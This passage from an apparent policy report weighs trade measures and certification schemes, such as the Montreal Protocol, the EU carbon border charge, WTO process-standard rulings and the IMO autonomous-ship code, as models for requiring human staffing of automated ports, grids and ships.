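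The original text of the Montreal Protocol, in UNEP's *Article 4*, gave members one year from its entry into force to ban imports of ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members. Members then had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and ban those too. The product ban was a much bigger threat to a country that hoped to export manufactured goods. Members also had to consider whether to ban products made with the chemicals but not containing them, which is the closest parallel to automation.

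The rule on exports was weaker at first, because only developing-country members had to stop selling to outsiders. Richer members could go on selling, but from 1993 these sales counted against their own limits. The treaty usually calculated a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that made 100 tonnes and exported 20 had consumed 80. If the 20 tonnes went to an outsider, the country was now treated as having consumed 100, and would have to use 20 tonnes less at home to stay within the same limit. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced this rule with a ban on exports to outsiders for all members, according to the consolidated text in NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019).

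A non-member could escape the bans if a meeting of the members found that it was fully complying with the treaty anyway. A member that had not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counted as a non-member for that chemical, so members faced the threat of a ban again each time they added a new chemical to the treaty.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could delay their cuts for ten years. The London meeting later set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined.

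| Date | Trade bans and payments | Membership |
|---|---|---|
| January 1989 | | 29 states and the European Community |
| January 1990 | Import ban on the chemicals begins | |
| June 1990 | Members agree on the fund and a wider export ban | |
| June 1991 | | China joins |
| June 1992 | | India joins |
| 1993 | Export ban and import ban on listed products begin | |
| September 2009 | | Every UN member has joined |

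### Why nearly everyone joined

Barrett gives the trade bans much of the credit, and argues that members rarely had to use them because the threat was enough. If he is right, the treaty is the best real example of the tipping point in the ten-state model. Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) gives the example of South Korea, which had planned to expand its CFC production and then saw that it would lose export markets.

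Taiwan is a better test in one respect, because payments can't explain its decision to phase out the chemicals. It isn't a member of the United Nations, so it could not join the treaty or draw on the fund. Its government has pointed to the risk of trade restrictions as a reason for the phase-out, though cheap substitutes and a wish for international respectability could also explain it.

Statistical studies disagree. Ulrich Wagner (2016) modelled ratification dates as moves in a game and found that countries became more willing to join as others did. The trade bans should have had this effect, but imitation would produce a similar pattern. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, found little sign that trading partners influenced the decision to ratify.

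The United States would have acted without any threat. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated the benefits to Americans up to 2165, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths.

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| All countries comply | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The United States acts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |

Acting alone would have repaid its cost about 65 times over. The estimates behind that figure are old and depend heavily on the value put on lives in the distant future, but they could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the decision. In the ten-state example, by contrast, a state that is the only one to keep its operators gets back 2 for every 5 it spends.

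Murdoch and Sandler (1997) take the argument from self-interest further. They studied 61 countries and found that many had cut CFC emissions substantially by 1989, when the treaty's first limits had barely begun. They suggest that the treaty mostly recorded what governments were willing to do anyway. But firms may have cut early because they knew the limits were coming. The study also offers little evidence about China and India, whose use of refrigerators was about to grow quickly.

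Substitutes for CFCs made everything else easier. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them. Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that regulation helped the company by creating a market for its replacements. The replacements cost several times as much per kilogram, but refrigerant is a small part of a refrigerator's price.

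These explanations probably apply to different countries. Self-interest is enough to explain why the United States joined, and the prospect of new sales explains why its largest producer stopped resisting. China and India held out for money and got it. The trade bans seem to have mattered most for export economies such as South Korea and Taiwan, and they also removed the temptation to become a haven for CFC factories. Nobody has measured how many countries would have stayed out without the bans.

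In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The ban on trading them with countries outside the amendment does not start until 2033, but more than 160 states have already ratified, including China, India and the United States. Either governments were responding to the trade ban years in advance, or they had enough other reasons to join. In the United States, chemical companies that made the next generation of refrigerants lobbied for ratification to avoid losing foreign markets.

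### What a steel importer owes in 2026

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism puts a price on imports instead of banning them. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers only had to report emissions from October 2023 to the end of 2025, but they owe money on goods that arrive from 1 January 2026 onward. Certificates for 2026 go on sale in February 2027, and importers have until 30 September 2027 to hand them in. Those who bring in 50 tonnes or less of the covered goods a year are mostly exempt.

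The charge follows the price of permits in the EU's own carbon market. European factories still get many of those permits free, so importers get a matching allowance. This allowance is 97.5 per cent of the full amount in 2026, shrinks each year and disappears in 2034.

Take 1,000 tonnes of steel from a blast furnace that emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel. Assume that the full free allowance is 1.4 tonnes and a permit costs €75. The importer owes, for each tonne of steel,

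$$(2.0-0.975\times 1.4)\times €75 = €47.63.$$

The charge on the whole shipment is €47,625, about 7 per cent of its value if steel sells for €650 a tonne. For steel from a plant that emitted 1.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, the importer would pay a charge of only €2.63 a tonne. In 2034, at the same permit price, the charge on the first plant's steel would be €150 a tonne.

The importer can deduct a carbon price that the producer has paid at home. If the exporting country charged €10 for each tonne of carbon dioxide and the EU credited it in full, €20 of the €47.63 would go to that country's treasury instead of to Europe. That gives its finance minister a reason to price carbon, but the steel company gains nothing. A company that sends a tenth of its 10,000 tonnes to Europe would pay €200,000 at home and reduce the European bill by only €20,000. Governments that depend on such companies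 will be tempted to set a low price or hand out free permits, which earn little credit because the EU deducts only what producers pay.

### Whether other countries priced carbon in response

Turkey is the clearest case. It sends about 40 per cent of its exports to the EU, and in July 2025 its parliament passed a climate law that provides for a national carbon market and allows Turkey to create its own border charge. As a candidate for EU membership, Turkey had other reasons to copy European climate law, but the EU's border charge gave it a deadline.

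The evidence on China is mixed. Its national carbon market opened in 2021, after years of regional trials, and at first covered only power stations. In March 2025 the government extended it to steel, cement and aluminium, all of which the European charge covers. The choice of industries suggests that trade mattered, although these industries are also among the country's biggest polluters and had long been on the government's list for expansion. Permits traded for less than €15 a tonne throughout 2025, and companies received most of them free.

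India passed the law behind its carbon market in December 2022, the same month EU negotiators agreed on the border charge. It built the market on an older scheme for trading energy savings. The new scheme gives factories targets for emissions per unit of output, so a factory that meets its target pays nothing. Meanwhile, Indian ministers have attacked the European charge as a trade barrier.

Britain already had a carbon price, so it has less to change. In May 2025 it agreed with the EU to work towards linking their carbon markets, partly so that exporters on each side could avoid the other's border charge. Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland are exempt because they share or link to the EU's market, but all four had joined or linked to it before the EU proposed the charge.

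Governments have also objected to the charge. Russia, already under heavy EU sanctions, brought the first formal complaint against it at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2025. China and India have criticised it in WTO committees. The United States instead used its bargaining power with the EU. In a joint statement of August 2025, which set a 15 per cent ceiling on American tariffs for most European goods, the European Commission said it would work to give American companies more flexibility under the charge.

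India sought an exemption from the EU's carbon border charge in trade talks but didn't get one. In the agreement they concluded in January 2026, the EU instead promised India any flexibility it gives another country, and it also offered money to help India cut emissions. The promise makes a special deal for the United States harder to grant, because the EU would have to offer India the same terms. A trade club on automation could use the same clause to help it resist demands for exemptions from its strongest trading partners.

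All of this happened before any importer had to buy a certificate, so it is evidence of what governments expected. Countries have adopted carbon pricing systems that might earn a deduction from the charge, but they have not matched the European price. This fits Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's simulations, in which border taxes alone achieved very little of the possible cut in emissions. A stricter test would compare industries that sell a lot to Europe with similar ones that don't, once the charge is large enough to notice.

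### How much of this carries over to automation

| | White phosphorus matches | CFCs and halons | EU carbon charge | Automated infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a substitute? | Yes, for under 5% more | Yes, within a few years | Some, often expensive | Human crews, at a continuing cost |
| Is the harm visible? | Yes, in workers' faces | Yes, in ozone measurements | In climate records | Lost jobs are; lost skill and dependence mostly aren't |
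| Is the product traded? | Yes | Yes, and so are goods containing them | Most covered goods | Some port and shipping services; water hardly at all |
| Are a few producers decisive? | Less so; Japan alone had over 200 factories | Yes | China makes over half the world's steel | A few equipment makers and large states |

The match and ozone treaties required companies to replace a harmful material with one that added little to the price of a match or a refrigerator, and some companies owned the patents on the replacement. The largest difference is that a human-operation rule requires companies to keep an older and more expensive method, the use of workers such as crane drivers, on which no firm holds a patent. Companies that sell training simulators or manual controls might support such a rule, but they are unlikely to have the influence that DuPont had.

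The loss of manual skill is also harder to see than the harms earlier agreements addressed. A doctor could see what phosphorus had done to a worker's jaw, and scientists could measure the hole in the ozone layer, but a grid crew that has forgotten how to restart the system looks competent until it has to try. Britain gave up on factory rules for matches after workers kept getting sick, and governments might similarly ignore the loss of manual skill until a serious blackout. Regular drills would reveal some of that loss earlier.

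Most countries import the cranes that unload their containers. Governments could copy the match treaty more closely by banning the import and sale of cranes or grid software that a crew can't operate by hand. An inspector could test the equipment before it entered service, without visiting a foreign port. The ban would keep manual operation physically possible, but a government would still need a staffing or drill rule to make sure that someone knew how to do it.

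Such a rule would also depend on very few producers. One Chinese state-owned company, ZPMC, makes most of the world's ship-to-shore cranes. It would probably add manual controls if enough large ports demanded them, since a second control system costs little compared with a lost sale. China would not have to join a treaty or change how it runs its own ports.

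## Certifying how imported goods were produced

A trade club that penalises goods made or carried by unattended infrastructure must find out who was on duty at the time, which is harder than testing a crane before a port buys it. The staffing evidence is in records that companies and governments keep abroad.

### Following 500 tonnes of aluminium

Suppose a smelter sells 500 tonnes of aluminium, about 20 containers, to a buyer in a club country. Smelting a tonne takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so filling the order took about 7,000. The containers leave through an automated port and change ships at a foreign hub. If the club wants qualified people on duty throughout, someone has to certify each step.

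| Step | What needs certifying | Who could certify it | From which records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | A qualified crew ran the control room while the smelter drew power | Energy regulator or outside auditor | Rosters, door-badge logs, alarm records, drill reports |
| Power stations | The same, for each station that fed the grid | Energy regulator or outside auditor | Rosters and dispatch records |
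| Smelter | When it made this batch | The smelter's auditor | Batch numbers and electricity meters |
| Port of loading | A crew was on duty when the cranes moved these containers | Port authority | Rosters and terminal software logs |
| Ships | Each had the crew its papers require | Flag state and port inspectors | Safe manning documents and rest records |
| Hub port | A crew was on duty there too | Another country's port authority | Rosters, and logs that match the container numbers |

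If the smelter made the batch over four days and the grid control room works three shifts a day, the importer needs evidence about 12 control-room shifts. Five power stations on the same schedule add another 60 shifts.

Electricity from all power stations mixes on the grid, so no record can show which station supplied a particular smelter. A trade club could consider every station that was running, but then one unattended station would count against the exports of every factory in the country. The club could instead let the smelter sign a contract with a staffed station, but the unattended stations would go on supplying everyone else.

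The club would also have to decide how far back in the supply chain to check. The smelter gets its raw material from a refinery, which gets its own from a mine, and the refinery and mine may be in two other countries. If the port's crane operators work remotely from another site, inspectors would have to visit that too.

### What trade law allows

A country whose aluminium the club turned away could complain to the WTO. The WTO's main agreement on goods, the GATT, generally forbids members to ban one another's products or to favour one member's goods over another's. The club would need an exception, and trade judges have changed their minds about whether the exceptions cover standards for how goods are produced.

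The first big case was about an American law that barred yellowfin tuna from countries whose fleets killed too many dolphins in the eastern tropical Pacific. Mexico's fleet could not exceed 1.25 times the American fleet's kill rate for the same period. Mexico complained, and in 1991 a GATT panel found against the United States. It reasoned that the law regulated fishing methods rather than tuna as a product, and that GATT's exceptions didn't let a country impose its own conservation policy beyond its borders. The panel also objected that Mexico could not know at the time whether it was complying, since the limit depended on what American boats did. A second panel ruled against the United States in 1994, after a European complaint. GATT members never adopted either report, so neither was binding.

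The next dispute went differently. The United States barred shrimp from countries that did not make their trawlers protect sea turtles as American ones had to, by fitting nets with a metal grid that lets turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that such a rule could fall under an exception for conserving natural resources, partly because the turtles also swim in American waters. But it found that the United States had applied the rule unfairly. It had

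- demanded essentially the same programme as its own
- refused shrimp that a boat had caught with the right net, if the boat's government had no certificate
- negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four that complained
- given some Caribbean countries three years to adapt, and others about four months.

The United States then agreed to accept programmes that protected turtles equally well by other means. Malaysia complained again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised rules.

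A staffing rule would have to fit one of the exceptions in Article XX of the GATT and then pass a general test that forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and disguised protectionism. The conservation exception that justified the turtle rule has little relevance to control rooms. The following exceptions are more promising.

| Exception | How a staffing rule might fit | The difficulty |
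|---|---|---|
| Human life or health | Unattended plants can kill people | Most of those people live in the exporting country, and the ban must be "necessary" |
| Public morals | Voters may think it wrong to leave such systems to machines | The club would need evidence that they do |
| Prison labour | It shows that labour conditions can justify a ban | It covers nothing but prisons |

The European Union has used the morals exception to defend a process standard. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that Europeans' disgust at how hunters killed seals could justify the EU's ban on seal products, although it faulted the ban's exemptions.

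Article XX has no exception for protecting jobs, so a club that defended its rule mainly as help for dockers would probably lose. The argument about self-sufficient AI would be stronger in one respect, because the danger reaches the club's own citizens, much as the turtles reached American waters. The club would still have to convince judges that the danger was real. A ban on goods from one unattended port would be much easier to defend than Nordhaus's uniform tariff, which applies even to products with no connection to an automated plant.

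Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, are more optimistic about a similar restriction on goods made with AI. They think that, at first sight, it would be compatible with trade law, though they say only that the exceptions can "arguably" apply to production methods. They also point to a separate clause that lets governments protect their essential security interests. Governments like that clause because it gives them wide discretion, but a club that invoked it over aluminium could expect other countries to invoke it over something else.

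The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can therefore leave the case unresolved by appealing, unless it has agreed to a substitute procedure. This weakens the threat of a legal challenge to a club, but it also removes a way for the club to settle disputes before they lead to retaliation.

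### Why the ozone treaty left circuit boards alone

The Montreal Protocol's members had agreed to consider banning imports of products made with CFCs but not containing them. In UNEP's *Decision V/17* (1993), they declared that "it is not feasible to impose a ban or restriction" on such imports at this stage. They asked their technical panel to keep the question under review but never introduced the ban.

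The decision gives no reasons, but electronics factories used one of the chemicals to clean circuit boards, and it evaporated afterwards, so a customs laboratory would have found little or nothing to measure. Refrigerators were easier to check because the gas was still inside. Most of the big electronics exporters had also joined the treaty by then, so few remained for the ban to target.

A staffing rule would resemble the circuit-board ban, but with even less to measure. Many more countries might also be outside the agreement at the start. The Montreal members could drop the circuit-board ban because other trade bans already threatened outsiders with substantial losses, whereas a club on automation would have no easier product ban to rely on instead.

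### How current schemes check foreign producers

Governments have since written several import rules that depend on how a foreign factory or farm produced the goods. The rules differ most in who has to prove this.

| Rule | Who has to prove what | If there is no proof |
|---|---|---|
| EU carbon border charge | The importer proves the plant's emissions | The importer pays on an assumed figure |
| US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act | The importer proves that goods linked to Xinjiang involved no forced labour | The goods can't enter |
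| EU forced-labour regulation | The authorities prove forced labour | The goods stay on sale |
| EU deforestation regulation | The importer shows that the risk of deforestation is negligible | The goods can't be sold |

Under the carbon charge, an importer can use either a plant's actual emissions, which an accredited verifier must confirm, or a default value set by the European Commission. Ojha and Raina (2026), in *Whose CBAM is it anyway?*, explain that the defaults include a mark-up, which is high and rising for steel and aluminium. If a country has no reliable data, the default is based on the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions for that product.

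In an example from Sluicebox, a company that sells carbon accounting, an importer of 10,000 tonnes of steel a year pays about €1.1 million more using default emissions values than using verified ones, or about €111 a tonne. Verifying the plant costs €5,000 to €50,000. At the higher price, a plant that sold Europe less than about 450 tonnes a year would do better to accept the default. These are a vendor's figures, but they explain why large producers want to be inspected and small ones may not bother.

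However, accreditation of the verifiers who inspect plants has been slow. By early January 2026, nearly 12,000 companies had applied for permission to import under the scheme, and 4,100 had received it. Ojha and Raina count only 403 verifiers on the EU's register, all accredited for Europe's own carbon market but not yet for this scheme. If each applicant bought from one plant and no two applicants shared a plant, each verifier would have about 30 plants to check. According to Accountancy Europe (2026), the rules require a physical visit in the first year but allow virtual visits later. At the end of July, the certification company DEKRA (2026) did not expect the first accreditations until around September.

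Ojha and Raina call the system "designed to fail" because a foreign company can collect all its data and still have to pay the default if it can't find an auditor. They are trade lawyers who wrote before the first deadline, which is in September 2027, so the shortage may ease. They suggest provisionally recognizing verifiers who already work to international standards. A staffing club would have a similar shortage in its first years, and its auditors would need to judge a crew's competence as well as read a meter.

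The American law is harsher. It presumes that anything made even partly in Xinjiang, in western China, involved forced labour. The importer must rebut this with "clear and convincing evidence", according to CBP, the US customs agency. Customs can also hold goods from other countries over a Xinjiang input at any level of the supply chain, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg warns.

Between October 2024 and April 2026, customs detained 17,651 shipments under the act and refused entry to 10,959 (62 per cent), according to Holland & Knight (2026). Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026) gives a much lower count, about 7,325 stopped shipments, for the year to September 2025. The two may be counting different things. The agency began counting individual import transactions in January 2026, according to *CBP Revamps Forced Labor Website and Updates UFLPA Dashboard* (2026)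 by the customs broker GHY.

The effort customs puts into enforcement also varies. US customs stopped only 14 shipments in July 2025, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, which mentions speculation that new tariffs were taking up the agency's time. A club that relied on each member's own customs service would have similar gaps in enforcement, and exporters would soon find them.

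The American law is workable largely because it presumes forced labour in goods from a named place, so officers don't need to prove what happened in a particular factory. The EU's forced-labour regulation has no such presumption. The authorities must establish forced labour through their own investigation, although they can rely on the available facts if a company or a foreign government refuses to cooperate. As adopted, the regulation applies from December 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

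The EU's deforestation regulation has been law since 2023 and covers palm oil, rubber, soy, coffee, cocoa, timber and beef. Importers must supply the coordinates of the land where producers grew the crop or kept the cattle. The EU has postponed the regulation twice. Large companies originally had to comply from December 2024. They now have until 30 December 2026, and small companies until 30 June 2027, according to HotNews.ro's *30 decembrie 2026*. Two months before the December 2026 date, Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) reported that major palm oil companies risked violating the regulation.

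The EU has retreated further on methane. After pressure from governments including France and the United States, the member states and the European Parliament agreed to delay its rules for importers of oil, gas and coal from January 2027 to January 2029, Arab News reports in *EU countries, Parliament agree to delay methane regulation by two years*. The Commission had already waived penalties for three years. Governments feared that importers could not find enough fuel that met the rules, and a club that refused goods from unattended ports could raise the same fear about supplies. The carbon charge started on time, perhaps because an importer without proof can still bring in the goods by paying more.

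### Rerouting and bad audits

An exporting country can meet the certification requirements without changing much. Suppose it ships aluminium through ten equally busy ports and sells a tenth of the metal to the club. It could fully staff one port, send all the club's aluminium through it and run the other nine without crews. Every certificate would be accurate, but the country would have kept only a tenth of its dockers.

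*Over-Exposed*, a 2023 report from Sheffield Hallam University, described solar panel manufacturers that had set up separate supply chains free of Xinjiang materials for some customers while still using those materials for others. The American law may have kept Xinjiang materials out of American imports without much effect on Xinjiang itself.

Goods can also change origin on the way. If a factory in a second country rolls the aluminium into car parts, customs will usually treat the parts as that country's product. HotNews.ro advises European importers to be wary of goods arriving from a country other than the one that produced them. The carbon charge closes a smaller loophole by adding up each importer's purchases over the year. SCS Global Services' *What EU Importers and Non-EU Manufacturers Need to Understand About CBAM Verification* notes that importers therefore gain nothing by splitting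 a large order into small exempt ones.

Inspectors may find nothing wrong with a dangerous site even when the inspection is genuine. In September 2012, weeks after the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi received a certificate for good working conditions, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a way to make third-party audits more accurate. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit on particulates, but independent checks found that 59 per cent did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some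 of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

A staffing club could copy all three changes cheaply, but it would need a different kind of recheck. The researchers could return to a chimney and measure it again. Since no one can observe a past night shift, the club would have to make an unannounced visit or compare logs.

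### Certifying countries instead

Trager and colleagues propose certifying whole jurisdictions and leaving each government to control its own companies. Their proposal is for advanced civilian AI, but most of it would also apply to infrastructure. It has four steps.

1. Governments with AI regulators share what they know and help other countries set up their own.
2. A group of states founds an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards with the national regulators.
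3. The organisation examines each country's laws and whether its regulator can enforce them, and certifies those that pass.
4. Participating states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop selling those countries specialised chips.

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that the process could begin with just a few major players. Small countries that can't afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their firms.

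*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) describes a basic and a strong version of the trade sanction. In the basic version, each state decides whether to impose the bans, while in the strong version a country must write them into its law before it can be certified. Punishing an outsider then becomes the default, and governments must make a political effort to avoid it. This partly answers Barrett's worry that members might not carry out a costly threat.

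For a staffing rule, the organisation would check that a country had a legal minimum crew for its ports and control rooms, a public list of those sites, and inspectors who visited them. It could then visit a random sample of the sites itself. If 8 of a country's 40 sites were secretly unattended, five visits would have a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, and ten visits a 92 per cent chance. Ten visits are far fewer than the 72 shifts behind one load of aluminium, and they would cover the country's exports for a year or more. A country could no longer get around the rule by sending club-bound cargo through its one properly staffed port.

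### The three models

In aviation, a UN agency audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and national authorities enforce the international standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration can restrict every airline from a country whose supervision falls short. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding American routes until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. Mexico changed its aviation law to get the restriction lifted.

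Shipping works in a similar way. The IMO audits governments but can't punish them, so the pressure comes from port inspections.

The model for money laundering is the Financial Action Task Force, which has 40 recommendations and puts countries with weak controls on a grey or black list. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen. A staffing certificate could likewise go to a country that has good laws but leaves its control rooms empty at night, although the task force assesses results as well as laws. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes all three bodies as somewhat more intrusive than self-reporting, since they check governments' rules and in some cases how well governments enforce them.

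Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 review of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and others as evidence that agreements with a trade component work better. But the review's clearest successes were treaties about trade and finance themselves, so it provides less evidence about attaching trade penalties to rules on other subjects.

### Objections to certifying countries

Trager and colleagues admit that powerful states disagree far more about AI than about air safety, and each state might use the organisation to study its rivals. The researchers would therefore leave inspections of the leading firms to those firms' own governments. This protects secrets, but other countries would have to trust the governments with the most reason to bend the rules. Inspecting rosters and drills reveals less than inspecting AI models, so a trade club with staffing rules could insist on sending foreign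 inspectors.

The strong version could also collapse quickly. Trager and colleagues expect that if a key market left, others might follow until only the weaker version or nothing remained. Software is hard to stop at a border because a country could buy an automated dispatcher as an online service from an uncertified supplier without anything passing through customs.

The proposed ban covers goods whose supply chains involve uncertified countries, so customs would still have to find out where the metal in a car part came from. The strong version could avoid this tracing, because if every certified country keeps out uncertified goods, anything made inside the club should be free of them. But each member would then have to give up uncertified aluminium altogether, including metal it only meant to process and sell on, and for many manufacturers that would cost more than the staffing rule.

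A certificate for a whole country also fails to distinguish between its ports. If one privately owned port dismissed its crew, the entire economy's exports could be at risk, so the organisation would be under strong pressure to overlook the dismissals. If the country lost its certificate, a port with a full crew would face the same penalty as a port with none, and would have less reason to keep its workers.

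This last point is also a legal problem under the shrimp ruling, in which the Appellate Body objected to the United States refusing properly caught shrimp because it came from uncertified countries. To avoid a similar objection, a club might have to let a staffed port in an uncertified country qualify on its own. The country could then send all its club-bound cargo through that port and run its other ports without staff.

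## Negotiating autonomous ships and single-pilot aircraft

A certificate that a foreign ship or port had enough people on duty would mean little until governments agreed how many people an automated system needs. Governments recently negotiated this question for cargo ships while drafting the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and it has been in effect as a voluntary code since 1 July 2026.

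The committee took up the subject in 2017 and first reviewed its existing treaties to see which assumed a crew on board. This scoping exercise, which it finished in 2021, sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy, from a crewed ship with some automated functions to one that makes its own decisions. The hardest problems affected many treaties, such as who is the master of a ship with no one aboard and whether a remote operator is a seafarer. In 2022 the committee therefore started on a separate code. It planned a voluntary version for 2024 and a mandatory one to be in force in 2028, but the voluntary version came two years late.

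The code's preamble acknowledges that IMO's older rules assume a minimum crew on board, and accepts "some adjustment to the accepted norms" on manual control from the ship. The code covers only cargo ships, and only where the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. Nearly all its provisions describe what owners and governments "should" do.

### A human master for every ship

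Under the IMO code, every autonomous ship should have a human master with the means to intervene, but the master can be in a remote operations centre on land. The other people who manage the ship's operation, on board or ashore, should be able to

- understand and interpret what the system reports
- supervise it and verify its decisions, "as appropriate"
- intervene or override it, "if required".

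This closely resembles the oversight article in the EU's AI Act, but under the code these people should also always be ready to take over the automated functions and have ample time to work out what is happening first. A flag state that took this seriously could not approve a job like the grid engineer's, which allows nine seconds for each instruction. The code also extends drills to the remote centre where appropriate, but sets no time limit for operators to regain control.

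As on conventional ships, the flag state sets the crew size in a minimum safe manning document. The document should now state which posts are on board and which are ashore, and the flag state should allow for breakdowns and emergencies as well as normal running. The remote centre needs its own document for each ship it operates. The code does not require anyone to be on board.

### One ship with nobody aboard

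A hypothetical container ship sails between two countries with nobody on board. It flies the flag of a third country, and its remote centre is in a fourth, where one operator watches this ship and two others. The code would apply to the ship roughly as follows.

| Moment | What the code calls for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first voyage | Certificates for the ship and the centre, and the level of safety expected of a conventional ship | How to measure that level; the flag state can let the ship operate provisionally during tests |
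| Planning the route | The master approves the plan, even if software wrote it | How closely the master checks it |
| An ordinary night | A qualified operator keeps watch from ashore, with duties that help them stay attentive | How many ships one operator can watch |
| The link fails | If necessary, the ship enters a fallback state that its designers defined in advance | What that state is; it might be to anchor |
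| Fire | Sensors locate it, and operators can control the extinguishers remotely | How soon outside help could arrive |
| A person in the water | The ship carries rescue equipment that works without a crew, and a way to talk to the centre | How an empty ship helps someone who can't climb aboard |
| Repairs at sea | The master is on board if anyone else is | Whether a visiting technician counts |

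Unlike the manual fallback described earlier, this kind works on an empty ship because it doesn't need a crew to take over. The ship only has to reach a condition in which it does no harm until someone restores normal operation. Anchoring may be safe in a quiet bay, but stopping in a busy strait endangers others, which is one reason the code may require several fallback states.

The rescue provisions are hard to reconcile with the rule that the master should be on board whenever anyone else is. If an uncrewed ship picked up a fisherman, the master should in principle be there too. The drafters can't have meant this, since they also provided for rescued people to talk to the remote centre, but the wording will need clarifying before it becomes mandatory.

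The code's record-keeping rules improve on conventional practice. Systems should log enough to reconstruct the ship's operation, including automated decisions and commands from ashore, and the remote centre should keep its data in tamper-proof storage. These logs could show that the same operator had answered alarms for 16 hours. However, owners need to keep the data for only 30 days, and the code gives the flag state and accident investigators access but does not mention port inspectors.

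### Whether a room ashore is part of the bridge

STCW, the main treaty on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, applies to people serving on board, so someone who steers a ship from an office is outside its ordinary scope. Under the IMO code, the flag state "may" consider the treaty's standards for staff in the remote centre. It may also treat the centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, or as part of the engine room, so that the watchkeeping rules can apply there.

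A firmer provision in the same chapter is that remote operators should be qualified to at least the level STCW requires. Flag states should therefore demand similar qualifications, but they could still differ on how operators stand their watches. Under the code, however, flag states should provide for enough rest when they set the number of operators, taking the existing rules into account.

IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records one delegation's objection to this flexibility. The delegation thought there was too little experience to decide whether a remote centre could count as part of the bridge, and wanted to wait for evidence from ships in service. The working group kept the wording.

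The choice affects enforcement. The Maritime Labour Convention also defines seafarers as people who work on board, so remote operators would normally depend on the labour law of the country where their centre is. Foreign port inspectors who boarded our container ship would find nobody to question, and a tired operator might be on another continent. The flag state, or an organisation acting for it, surveys and certifies the centre.

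Flag states may also count experience in a remote centre as sea service when they renew certificates. This makes it easier for experienced officers to move ashore, but after some years a person legally in command of a ship might have had no recent practice handling one from its bridge. Someone who wants to preserve manual skill would also ask for regular time at sea.

### One master for several ships

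Under the code, a ship has only one master at a time, but command can pass to another person during a voyage. Each shift in the remote centre could therefore have its own master. The negotiators postponed deciding whether one person may be master of several ships at once.

Their text does cover centres that run several ships. Such a centre should have a watchkeeping plan approved by every flag state involved, and its screens should sort alarms by ship and let an operator pass some of them to a colleague. If a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the flag state may need to review its original assumptions.

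The economic incentive is strong. Staffing one operator's seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sickness. If each ship needs the operator's full attention 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other ships, the saving and the risk are as follows.

| Ships per operator | People needed per ship | Hours a week when two or more ships need full attention |
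|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 14.5 |

The 5 per cent figure is a guess, and assuming independence is optimistic because a storm or a communications fault could affect all ten ships together. Under the code, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control for the duration of an emergency. A master responsible for ten ships could do this properly for only one of them. A limit on ships per master would therefore set a minimum staffing level, and it is probably the most important number for the mandatory code to include.

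### Who asked for what

The IMO report often records opinions without naming the delegations that held them, and it doesn't identify who first proposed that the master should be aboard whenever anyone else is. The rule helps people who might otherwise sail without a captain. But it could encourage owners to remove everyone from their ships. An owner who keeps a single engineer on board must also pay for a master there, and can avoid having either aboard by moving the engineer's work ashore.

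The delegation from the Cook Islands, a Pacific state that registers foreign ships, thought the draft paid too little attention to the people involved. It asked how IMO would secure a fair transition to other work for the many seafarers affected, particularly those from developing countries. The adopted code doesn't cover this, since it deals with safety and security rather than employment. Other delegations wanted the trial period to take account of countries that supply seafarers, and warned that many developing countries lack the expertise to supervise autonomous ships. One state reserved the right to regulate their entry into its waters.

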